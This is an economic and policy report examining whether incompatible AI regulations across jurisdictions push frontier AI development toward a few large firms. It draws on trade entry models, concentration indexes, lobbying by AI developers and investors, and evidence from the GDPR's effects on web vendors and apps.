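# Whether incompatible AI rules concentrate frontier development in a few large firms

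## What it means for AI rules to be incompatible and for development to be concentrated

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually sell the same models in many countries, and those countries have begun to regulate AI separately. The European Union has a general AI Act, and China has rules for particular technologies. In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive law, and individual states write their own AI laws. One worry is that this favours large firms. A company with a big legal department can follow twenty sets of rules and a company of fifteen people perhaps cannot, so differences between laws might over time leave the most advanced AI to a few firms. The firms at issue are frontier developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day.

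The worry is a chain of claims, and the conclusion needs every link:

1. Jurisdictions impose different requirements on the same AI product.
2. Meeting several sets of requirements costs a firm more than meeting one.
3. The extra cost is heavier for small firms, relative to their size, than for large ones.
4. Some small firms therefore leave markets, or never enter them.
5. With fewer firms growing up behind the leaders, frontier development narrows.

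In *Why Global Coordination is Necessary for Regulating AI*, an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Fritz and Giardini describe reading eleven AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coding 70 requirements. The two oversee the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based database of digital regulation. They found that governments that endorse the same broad principles differ in which principle they stress, in the policy tools they use to pursue it, and in the detail of each requirement. They argue that these differences multiply compliance work until some firms cut back their international operations, that small firms suffer most, and that "only large firms may afford to maintain a presence across the globe".

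Their data cover the first link, and the rest is argument. Their examples of firms holding back products or leaving countries are Meta, OpenAI and Apple, all large firms. They also don't reach the fifth link, because they discuss who can sell worldwide, not who can train a frontier model.

The third link depends on how the law treats firms of different sizes. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* summarises research by the economist Francesco Trebbi and colleagues, who found that the average US firm spent about 3% of its wage bill on regulatory compliance between 2002 and 2014. If the law treats all firms alike, that burden can shrink relative to a firm's size as it grows, which hurts small competitors and discourages new ones. If the law exempts small firms, the burden falls on larger ones, and some companies may stay small to keep the exemption.

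### Differing rules and strict rules

A rule regime is one jurisdiction's binding AI requirements and the body that enforces them. Stringency is how demanding a single regime is. Regulatory divergence is the difference between regimes' requirements for the same product or risk, regardless of how strict each regime is.

Stringency and divergence are different properties of rules, as phone chargers show. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, three scholars who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, recall that Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU made them mandatory. The EU rule was strict because it left manufacturers no choice of socket, but Apple could satisfy it with one redesign and sell the redesigned phone everywhere. Suppose instead that ten countries each accepted almost any safe charger, but each required its own label and a certificate from its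 own laboratory. None of these rules would be strict, but a manufacturer would have to go through ten rounds of testing and labelling, at much the same cost whether it sold a hundred million phones or five thousand.

The remedies also differ. Relaxing each of the ten mild rules a little would still leave ten certificates, while harmonization, in which several jurisdictions adopt one common rule, would remove nine of them. Harmonization would not help a firm that could not afford the USB-C redesign.

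Apple's choice also shows that different laws do not always lead to different products. A company can build one product to the strictest law and sell it everywhere, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act will have this effect, because Meta and Apple responded to legal uncertainty by delaying or withholding AI products in Europe. They also describe a benign kind of fragmentation, in which countries keep their own rules and companies operate across borders anyway. They think this works where compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little. AI models do not seem to meet the second condition, because they cost a great deal to build and comparatively little to supply to each additional customer.

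Countries can end up with incompatible rules without intending to. Nordås (2016) explains in *OECD: 21st Century Trade Agreements & Regulatory Coherence* that, for services in general, most countries wrote their rules when markets were local and they had no reason to look at what their neighbours were doing.

### Duplicate, additional and contradictory requirements

"Incompatible" covers several situations with quite different costs. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Requests Public Comment* (2023) distinguishes cybersecurity rules that are inconsistent or contradictory from those that repeat each other but have different enforcers.

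Duplicate requirements make a firm do the same thing twice. Fritz and Giardini give the example of incident reports. Brazil and the EU are adding a duty to notify authorities of AI incidents on top of similar duties in cybersecurity and data protection law, so a firm that suffers one breach may have to file several notices in each market, with different deadlines, contents and recipients. The extra notices teach the firm nothing new and take up staff time that could go to fixing the breach.

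Additional requirements oblige a firm to do something extra in one place. A January 2026 opinion article in Fortune describes a hiring tool that must meet record-keeping and anti-bias testing rules in California and undergo an impact assessment in Colorado and an independent bias audit in New York City. One tool can satisfy all three sets of requirements with enough paperwork, so they are not contradictory, although the article presents them that way. A firm can treat the combined rules as a single stricter rule and build to that, which makes the effect of divergent rules close to that of strict ones.

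Requirements are contradictory when one product cannot satisfy all of them. At a Washington panel in December 2026, the trade-group head Matt Schruers pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could verify them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These laws may not fully contradict each other, since a service that checks a document and deletes it at once could comply with a limit on keeping data, though not with a ban on collecting it. When requirements do contradict each other, a firm cannot comply by doing more paperwork and has to build a separate version for each place or stay out of one of them.

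Evidence from outside AI suggests that the distinction matters. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova studied overlapping US federal agencies and found that the harm to firms came partly from redundancy but more from inconsistency between agencies. The OECD divides the costs of divergence into three kinds: finding out what each rule requires, altering the product to comply, and proving compliance to each authority. Additional rules like those in the hiring example create all three costs, while duplicate rules mostly create the first and third. The OECD reports that the size of these costs remains largely unknown.

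### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales or frontier development. The usual measure for sales is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant.

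Take a market of four firms in which the smallest leaves and the other three absorb its customers in proportion to their own size.

| Firm | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 44.4 | 1,975 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 22.2 | 494 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | about 3,580 |

The market was already highly concentrated, and D's exit adds about 580 points to the index. If all of D's customers had gone to A, the index would have reached 3,800. The effect of an exit therefore depends on both which firm leaves and where its customers go.

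When a startup never enters the market, the HHI doesn't change, because the startup has no market share. Yet firms that stay out are half of the fourth link. The merger guidelines also allow counting the significant competitors instead. The Justice Department recommends this count for markets where shares are hard to measure, and frontier development is one of them, since a model in training has no sales.

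Concentration can mean at least three things: a few firms make most AI sales in one country, a few firms supply most AI services worldwide, or only a few firms develop frontier models. Counting developers and measuring sales can therefore give opposite answers. When a developer withdraws from a small country, sales there become much more concentrated, but worldwide supply hardly changes and the number of frontier developers stays the same. A country may also have hundreds of competing AI services that all run on models from the same three companies.

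Diverging rules could even widen the gap between regional and worldwide measures of concentration. The Digital Policy Alert (2024) study behind Fritz and Giardini's article warns that the global market could split into isolated regional blocs. Suppose one firm is the only supplier in two regions of equal size, until incompatible rules drive it out of one and a local developer takes over that whole market. Each region still has a monopoly and an HHI of 10,000, but the worldwide HHI falls from 10,000 to 5,000 because there are now two developers instead of one. Evidence that concentration is rising in one country's sales is therefore not enough to show whether fewer firms are developing frontier AI worldwide.

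### Who makes the claim, and who gains from it

Most of the public argument has been in the United States, over whether Congress should override state AI laws (preemption). Startup investors argue most directly that incompatible rules concentrate development in large firms. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that large platforms dislike a patchwork of state laws but have the lawyers and engineers to manage it. A startup may not have one full-time lawyer, and has to take engineers off the product whenever a state changes its rules. The mechanism is plausible, but a16z's returns depend on startups, so one would expect the firm to make this argument. It has also acknowledged a gap in the evidence, complaining in *The Evidence Gap* that judges who must weigh the costs and benefits of state laws "almost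 never have the data to do this well".

Large developers make the claim as well. OpenAI (2025) urged California's governor to avoid duplicating federal and international rules and said of compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In its letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked the state to exempt small developers and to count a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. That is close to mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own.

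If a patchwork of rules protects large developers from challengers, OpenAI was lobbying to remove its own protection. Perhaps complying with many rules hurts the company more than having fewer rivals helps it, or perhaps it expected a single national rule to be lighter than the state rules it would replace. Its later conduct doesn't fully fit either explanation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar frontier safety laws and proposed that other states copy them. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company supported four more state bills. Yet *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes campaign groups, backed by OpenAI and a16z, that spent heavily in the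 2026 elections to block state AI rules.

Opponents of state AI laws often conflate differences between the laws with how strict they are. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), objects to differences between states' rules, describing "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" as a burden "particularly for start-ups". It also objects to strict rules, criticizing "cumbersome regulation" and calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

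The chief economist of Schruers's group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the group's own assumptions, about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Even if the estimate is right, it is not evidence about whether small firms survive.

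A person can favor uniform rules and also want them to be strict. Keith reports that Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel as Schruers, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. His proposal would make the rules more uniform across states and stricter in most of them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended the states' freedom to experiment but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

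The cases cited in this debate seldom isolate the effect of differing rules. The Fortune article opens with PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent more than $344,000 per deployment and later closed. It does not separate the cost of meeting any safety rule from the added cost of meeting several different ones. The article also cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers, who calculated that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs, those that do not grow with a firm's sales, would turn a startup's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue and other costs stay the same, that 20-point drop implies that the startup already spends a tenth of its revenue on fixed compliance costs, which may be typical in some lines of business but far from typical in others.

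PerceptIn was not a frontier developer, and neither is a three-person company with a hiring tool. A rival explanation for concentration is that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few firms could pay for it even if every country had identical rules. On that view, compliance costs may well drive startups out of business, but those startups were never going to reach the frontier, and the number of developers there would be small anyway. Both explanations could be partly true if the added cost of differing rules keeps out the few firms that could otherwise just afford to compete. Showing that would take evidence that there are fewer frontier developers than computing costs alone would explain, and that the cause is the differences between rules rather than their strictness.

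## How separate rules raise the size a firm needs to enter

A firm sells in a foreign country if its profit there covers the cost of entry. When much of that cost is the same for every firm, only firms that expect large sales enter. Trade economists built a model on this idea to explain why only some firms in an industry export. The same model quantifies the claims that compliance burdens small firms more and therefore keeps some of them out of markets.

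### The entry cutoff

In *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, Melitz (2003) models firms that differ in productivity. A more productive firm makes its product at lower cost or, equivalently in the model, makes a better product at the same cost, so it sells more. To export, a firm pays a fixed cost for each foreign market, plus shipping costs and tariffs on each unit. Part of the fixed cost comes from studying the foreign country's regulations and adapting the product to its standards, including testing and labelling. Melitz cites an estimate that entering export markets cost Colombian chemical plants more than $1 million on average.

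In simplified notation, let s be a firm's size and V_j the yearly operating profit that a firm of size 1 would earn in market j. A firm of size s then earns s × V_j there. If meeting the market's requirements costs F_j, the firm enters when

s × V_j ≥ F_j

so the smallest firm that can profitably enter has size F_j / V_j. This is the entry cutoff. It rises with the cost of the rule and falls with the value of the market, which means that the same rule excludes more firms from a small country than from a large one. Size here means sales potential, not headcount. Fifteen people with an excellent model may be a large firm in this sense.

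Melitz shows that firms divide into exporters and non-exporters only because entering a foreign market has a fixed cost. Without that cost, tariffs and shipping costs, however high, would reduce how much each firm sells abroad, but every firm would still export. He also notes that when entry costs differ between countries, more productive firms serve more countries.

Reyes (2010), in *Product Standards Harmonization and Firm Heterogeneity in International Trade*, applied the model to three countries in order to study harmonization. Firms in the home country can export to a market with strict product standards and to another with lax ones. For each market j, Reyes derives the highest production cost per unit at which a firm can still export profitably:

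c_j = (σ − 1)/σ × [d_j / (σ × f_j)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here d_j is the strength of demand in the market after allowing for competition, f_j is the fixed cost of meeting the market's standards, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. The first fraction reflects the markup firms charge over their costs, and the exponent converts a difference in sales into a difference in production cost. Firms with higher production costs can enter when demand is stronger or the standards are cheaper to meet.

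If the two foreign markets adopt one standard, a firm pays a single fixed cost, f_common, and gains access to both:

c_both = (σ − 1)/σ × [(d_strict + d_lax) / (σ × f_common)]^(1/(σ − 1))

In terms of size, the cutoff changes from F_j / V_j for each market to F_common / (V_strict + V_lax) for the pair.

Reyes assumes that the common standard costs more to meet than the old lax one and less than the old strict one, so a firm that used to export only to the lax market now pays more but reaches more customers. If the new standard costs almost as much as the strict one, the weakest of these firms stop exporting. If it costs little more than the lax one, they all enter the strict market, and some firms that had never exported begin to. In both cases, firms that already sold in the strict market lose sales there to the newcomers. Reyes tested the model on US electronics makers exporting to Europe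 and found largely this pattern.

### An example with three markets

Suppose a firm of size 1 would earn $1,000 million a year in the first market, $600 million in the second and $200 million in the third, and that each market's rule costs $10 million a year to meet. The entry cutoffs are 10/1,000 = 0.01, 10/600 = 0.017 and 10/200 = 0.05. A firm of size 0.03 sells in the first two markets and skips the third, where it would earn $6 million and pay $10 million.

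The table compares this starting point with four other sets of rules.

| Rules | Smallest firm that can sell anywhere | Smallest firm that can sell in the third market |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate rules, $10m each | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Third market repeats the first market's rule, and a second filing costs $2m | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Third market's rule contradicts the others, and a separate model costs $100m more | 0.01 | 0.55 |
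| One common rule, $10m | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| One common rule, $30m | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Duplicate rules do little harm in this example, because a firm that already complies in the first market only has to pay for a filing to enter the third. Contradictory rules raise the third market's cutoff elevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.55, because the firm must recover the cost of a separate model from that market alone. They don't affect the first two markets. Customers in the third market are harmed most, since they can now buy only from very large firms.

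A common rule costing $10 million lowers the cutoff for all three markets to 10/1,800, or 0.0056, so some firms too small to sell anywhere under separate rules can now sell everywhere. A common rule costing $30 million would instead force some small firms to close. A firm of size 0.012, for example, used to serve only the first market, where it earned $12 million and paid $10 million to comply. Under the common rule it would earn $21.6 million across all three markets, which is less than the $30 million cost. A firm of size 0.5 would pay the same $30 million it already paid for three separate rules.

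A common rule lowers the minimum size a firm needs to enter even one market if it costs less than $18 million and raises it if it costs more, even though the three separate rules cost $30 million together. Harmonization can therefore save money for every firm that sells in all three markets and still eliminate the smallest firms, which had been paying for only one rule. Mutual recognition, under which each market accepts compliance with any of the three original rules, avoids this problem. The firm of size 0.012 could keep meeting its home rule and also sell in the other two markets. However, governments would have to accept products built to the weakest of the three rules.

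Buyers don't always lose when small firms leave. In Melitz's model, the least productive firms exit when trade opens, their market shares pass to more productive ones, and consumers gain. But the model contains so many firms that none can influence prices, so it cannot show what happens when an exit leaves three competitors instead of four.

### When a firm pays only for the strictest rule

So far the firm has paid for each market's rule separately. Under the Brussels effect, it pays only for the strictest one. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for this. The strictest jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and a political preference for strict rules. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as sales to its own consumers. Finally, the firm's product must be "non-divisible", meaning that making different versions for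 different markets is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive.

The first condition again concerns whether a firm chooses to enter a market. American carmakers sell almost no cars in the EU, so they could ignore its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles. Korean and Japanese carmakers complied because they sell many cars there.

Non-divisibility, the difficulty or expense of making separate versions for different markets, determines whether a firm also changes the product it sells elsewhere. Bradford reports that Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals regulation because separate production lines would have cost too much. Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its operations worldwide. Film distributors, by contrast, could code DVDs by region at little cost, so they kept different versions.

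In the example, suppose the second market's rule is the strictest and costs $16 million to meet, and a product that meets it also meets the other two rules. Making separate versions would cost $36 million ($16 million plus $10 million for each of the other two markets), so selling one version saves $20 million. But if the stricter version earns 5% less in the other two markets, a firm of size 0.1 gives up $6 million by selling only that version, while a firm of size 0.5 gives up $30 million. The smaller firm therefore does better with one version and the larger firm with separate versions, unless the cost of maintaining separate versions also grows with the firm. Smaller firms can thus avoid some of the cost of divergence by building to the strictest rule, though they still have to afford meeting that rule.

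One country may also be stricter on data and another on testing. Bradford points out that a firm with a non-divisible product then meets the toughest rule on each topic, so the combined rules it follows are stricter than any single government required. Complying with them may be expensive, but the firm pays for it only once.

None of this works when one government requires what another prohibits, because no single version of a product can comply with both. One product can satisfy a strict country and a lenient one because the lenient country permits, but does not require, what the strict country forbids. For example, when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the companies could obey both the EU and the United States by not merging, since the US authorities had allowed the merger but had not ordered it.

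The cost of a second version of an AI system depends on which part of the system the rules cover. A developer can switch off a feature or filter certain answers in one country without changing the underlying model. But if two countries impose opposite requirements on training data, the developer may have to train two models. The $100 million in the example applies to this second case.

Contradictions in this narrow sense are probably rarer than the word "incompatible" suggests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes Chinese and EU requirements as incompatible in ways that technical standards alone cannot reconcile, because China seeks national control over AI and the EU emphasizes rights. These different aims make a common rule hard to negotiate, but a single model might still be able to obey both sets of rules. Firms may also split a product when no contradiction forces them to.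 *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a rule that required Google to release its search model. Website owners could exploit the model to climb the rankings, so Google might run one algorithm in the EU and keep another secret for the rest of the world.

### Why large firms might favour costly rules

The entry model treats rules as given, but firms lobby over them. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. They argued that the dominant firm may gain more from raising its competitors' production costs than from undercutting their prices. Undercutting loses money until the competitors leave, whereas raising their costs is profitable immediately because they produce less and the dominant firm can charge more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard,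 which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to a dominant firm that already meets it.

The strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. That price depends on what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, because they decide how much to produce based on that cost. A fixed compliance cost does not change the cost of an extra unit, so in this version it affects prices only if it drives some competitors out or stops new ones from entering.

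Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that a firm can profit from raising fixed costs for the whole industry, even when its own costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. The condition is that losing one competitor helps the remaining firms more when there are few of them than when there are many, as it does in most standard models of competition among a few firms.

In one such model, profits before fixed costs are proportional to 900 for a firm alone in the market, 400 for each of two firms, 225 for each of three and 144 for each of four. With fixed costs of 150 on this scale, three firms can survive and each keeps 75, but a fourth would lose money. If one firm persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises everyone's fixed costs to 225, three firms would each earn nothing, so one leaves and the remaining two keep 175 each. The lobbying firm pays 75 more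 for compliance but more than doubles its profit. It would gain even if the rule had cost it twice as much as its rivals. Hviid and Olczak reason that a rival would leave first because a firm would not push for such a rule unless it meant to stay, and its rivals can work this out.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler proposed that industries seek rules for their own benefit and that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also explained that an industry might prefer a barrier to entry over a subsidy because it would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer the money attracted.

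Some of Stigler's evidence, though, shows regulation favouring small firms. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. He thought small firms generally had more political influence than their market share would suggest. That influence may also help explain why AI laws exempt small companies.

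These theories explain why a large firm might want expensive rules better than they explain why it might want rules that differ. In the three-market example, replacing three $10 million rules with one $30 million rule costs a large firm nothing extra and removes its smallest competitors. A cheap common rule would let new competitors in. Similarly, Bradford writes that exporters that have already adapted to EU standards often lobby their own governments to adopt them, so that domestic competitors that don't export must bear the same cost. If that lobbying succeeds, rules become more alike and more demanding, and small firms may suffer because the rules are strict rather than because they differ.

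A large AI developer's support for a single national rule is therefore weak evidence of its motives unless we know what the rule would cost and whom it would exempt. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to exempt small developers, which fits the theory poorly. But a large developer gives up nothing by supporting an exemption that covers only firms that could never threaten it. The firms just above the exemption matter most, because they pay the full cost and are the most likely to become rivals.

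### Whether the assumptions hold

#### Fixed costs

The entry model depends on compliance costs not growing with sales. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *International Spillovers of Quality Regulations*, tested this for goods by combining data on technical and health regulations in 71 countries with customs records of exporters. Countries with more regulations had fewer foreign exporters, but the average exporter sold as much there as elsewhere. Distance, which adds to the cost of every shipment, reduced both the number of exporters and their average sales. This contrast suggests that regulations act mainly as a fixed cost. The evidence is imperfect, because average sales should rise if only the smallest exporters drop out, so a flat average may mean that the rules also reduced the sales of the firms that stayed.

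*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that firms would pay a significant share of the costs of the EU's draft AI Act only once. Other duties, such as having people review a system's decisions or checking users' ages, cost more as use grows. These lower the value of a market to large and small firms alike. If they took a tenth of operating profit in the third market, its cutoff would rise only from 0.05 to 0.056.

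#### Buying compliance from specialists

A small firm can hire a specialist instead of employing its own lawyers in every country. The specialist can study a rule once and sell the result to hundreds of clients, which turns a $10 million cost into a much smaller fee. Software could reduce that fee further. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance checks, because checking by hand will become impractical as AI products multiply and face several jurisdictions' rules. If a specialist could meet the third market's requirements for $2 million, the cutoff there would fall from 0.05 to 0.01.

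Specialists are most useful for working out what a rule requires and proving compliance. They can do less to change the product, and they cannot remove contradictions between rules. They also need many similar clients to spread their costs. Thousands of companies sell hiring tools or customer-service bots, so a market for compliance services should develop for them. But rules written only for frontier models apply to a handful of developers, whose systems differ and who keep the details secret. Outsourcing will probably help the typical AI startup much more than a firm trying to reach the frontier.

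#### Wanting to serve every market

Many firms never export, and a firm that sells only in its home market can ignore foreign rules. In the example, a firm of size 0.012 makes a modest profit this way. Whether a frontier developer could do the same depends on the cost of developing its model, which the example leaves out.

If development costs $1 billion a year, a firm that sold only in the first market would need a size of 1.01 to recover this and the cost of complying with one rule. It would need a size of only 0.572 if it sold in all three markets under separate rules. High development costs therefore make access to many countries more important, and a frontier developer has more to lose than a hiring-tool startup if it cannot enter them.

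The same cost also makes ordinary compliance matter less. Replacing the three separate rules with one $10 million rule would lower the required size by 2%, from 0.572 to 0.561. If the third market's rule contradicted the others and required a separate $100 million model, the required size would rise about 10%, from 0.572 to 0.628. For a product that costs only $50 million a year to develop, the three ordinary rules would raise the required size by 31% compared with a single rule. On these figures, rules that differ without contradicting each other keep out firms with cheap products far more than firms that train frontier models, and contradictions matter at the frontier only when they force a developer to build something nearly as expensive as the model itself or to give up a large market.

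## What happened to market shares after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and erase it. It covers companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

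The GDPR is useful evidence because it took effect on a known day and researchers could see which suppliers websites used, so they could track market shares from week to week.

### Which suppliers websites kept

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell their ads, count their visitors and host their videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers and often passes on data that identifies the visitor. Software can identify a site's vendors by recording these contacts. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used this method on more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They connected through a service that made them look like a visitor in France, and scanned the sites 14 times, once just before the GDPR deadline and then repeatedly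 until December 2018.

A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the cut came within days of the deadline. The HHI for the whole industry, calculated from each vendor's share of all the links between sites and vendors, rose by 17%, from 145.7 to 171.0. It would not have changed if sites had cut every vendor in equal proportion.

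| Vendor type | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Advertising vendors account for half of the links that the researchers could classify. Their concentration index rose by the largest percentage but stayed low, partly because sites use several ad vendors at once. Audience measurement and social media were already highly concentrated, and their indexes rose by 239 and 161 points, well above the 100-point increase that the US merger guidelines treat as significant. Concentration fell in two small categories, customer-service chat and ads that imitate a site's own content, so cutting vendors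 does not always favour the leader.

Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase. Without them, the index fell from 46.0 to 43.2. The industry-wide index also understates Google's position, because it treats Google's advertising, analytics and hosting services as separate vendors. Their combined share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. If they were counted as one firm, Google's contribution to the index would rise from about 829 points before the deadline to 1,018 after it.

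Google and Facebook also lost customers. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the proportion using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Their market shares rose because other vendors lost proportionally more. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or vendors' revenue, so they could not tell whether the two companies used their larger shares to charge more.

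### Why customers kept the largest vendors

In *Data minimization & concentration*, a set of slides on the same research, Johnson and Shriver suggest several ways a privacy law could favour large firms. Large firms have more resources for compliance, and users may consent more readily to a few familiar names. Business customers may also prefer large vendors, either for their products or because they seem legally safer.

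Concentration rose by about 25 points both among sites that had installed a tool for cookie notices or consent and among sites that had not, which is evidence against consent as the cause. Vendors leaving Europe also explain little of the rise, since the largest one to disappear completely from sites with mostly EU visitors had been on only 101 of them. The remaining explanation is the websites' own choices about which vendors to keep. Among sites that had used both Google's ad platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of the two, 98.9% kept Google. The figure was 93.5% for Google Analytics and 87.2% for Facebook when compared with other social media vendors.

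Websites had a legal reason to be careful about which vendors they kept. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* that a site remains partly responsible for what happens to data it shares with a vendor. The European Court of Justice has held a site and its vendor jointly responsible even where the site could not control what data the vendor received. Users can sue the site for damages. A site that cannot inspect a vendor's practices can lower its risk by using fewer vendors, or by choosing large ones with the resources to handle a legal challenge.

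This channel does not depend on the entry cutoff. A small vendor can comply fully at a cost it can afford and still lose business because its customers cannot verify its compliance. Exempting small vendors from some duties might not help them and could make customers more suspicious.

Something similar could happen with AI. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model and offers it in ten countries needs to know that the model is lawful in all ten. Checking a little-known supplier against ten sets of rules takes more work than checking it against one, so differing rules might push the bank towards a well-known supplier. This is an extrapolation, since websites were reacting to a single law, the GDPR.

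Johnson and colleagues accept that the large vendors may have had better products, in which case a site cutting its list for any reason, not just legal caution, would have kept them. Concentration rose much more among vendors that probably handle personal data (19.3%) than among the rest (5.6%), which suggests that legal risk mattered. But sites cut advertising vendors, which rely heavily on personal data, more than most other vendors, and deeper cuts would make any preference for the market leader more visible.

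### How long the shift lasted

By December 2018 the average site had as many vendors as before the deadline, and the industry-wide HHI was less than 1% above its starting point. Because the 17% rise had nearly disappeared within seven months, it is weak evidence of a lasting change in market structure. Advertising was the main exception. Sites still used 6.3% fewer ad vendors than before the deadline, and that market was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators also watched advertising more closely than any other part of the industry.

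Most of the recovery came from websites connecting to existing vendors they had not used before. Only a third of the links between websites and vendors that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year. The industry had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues calculate that continued growth at the earlier rate would explain about a fifth of the recovery. The spread of consent tools explains less than 2%.

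Weak enforcement may explain more. Regulators criticized the industry repeatedly but fined no one in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. If fear of fines caused the original shift, the shift should have faded when no fines came and returned when enforcement looked likely. Johnson and colleagues found some sign of this. Vendor use fell and concentration rose again in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a revised consent standard, and in spring 2021, when a French compliance deadline arrived.

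All these figures come from comparing the same sites before and after an event. The researchers found no group of sites unaffected by the GDPR to use as a comparison, so they relied most on the first week, when other trends had little time to affect the results. The figures are therefore good evidence of an immediate shift towards large vendors, but at best suggestive evidence that the shift would have lasted under serious enforcement.

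### Sites outside the law's reach

Peukert and colleagues used a public archive of website scans to follow 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018. The year of data from before the deadline let them adjust for existing trends. Sites aimed at EU audiences cut their contacts with outside web domains by 8.1%, while sites aimed elsewhere, which the law mostly did not cover, cut theirs by 2.4%.

The cut at non-EU sites fits the Brussels effect, since some global companies applied the GDPR to all their users. But the effect was partial, as organizations with sites in several countries cut outside contacts much more at their EU addresses than at their others. By the researchers' estimate, non-EU sites returned to their earlier level after four months, while EU sites would take 22 months. The decline in third-party cookies, the small files that let vendors recognize a browser from site to site,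 lasted longer.

Google gained in this study as well, with its share of contacts from EU sites rising by half a percentage point, or 2.2% of its earlier share. It gained most in analytics and advertising, where it was already strongest. Its share at non-EU sites rose by only a tenth of a point. With all of Google's services counted as one firm, the HHI for sites with EU audiences rose about 3% from roughly 910, but it fell when Google was excluded. Peukert and colleagues found no significant rise in concentration among non-EU sites.

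The two studies agree on who gained but differ a good deal on how much. One reason is probably that the archive scans websites from California, so it misses changes that sites made only for European visitors. Another is that Peukert and colleagues averaged over six months, while the 17% figure describes the peak.

### Apps, startups and the cost of data

Market shares among existing vendors don't count firms that never start. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked for these missing firms in Google's app store, tracking 4.1 million apps every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but about 600,000 did in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding months, the store lost roughly a third of its apps. Those apps had accounted for only about 3% of usage, as one would expect if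 compliance had a fixed cost that unpopular apps could not recover.

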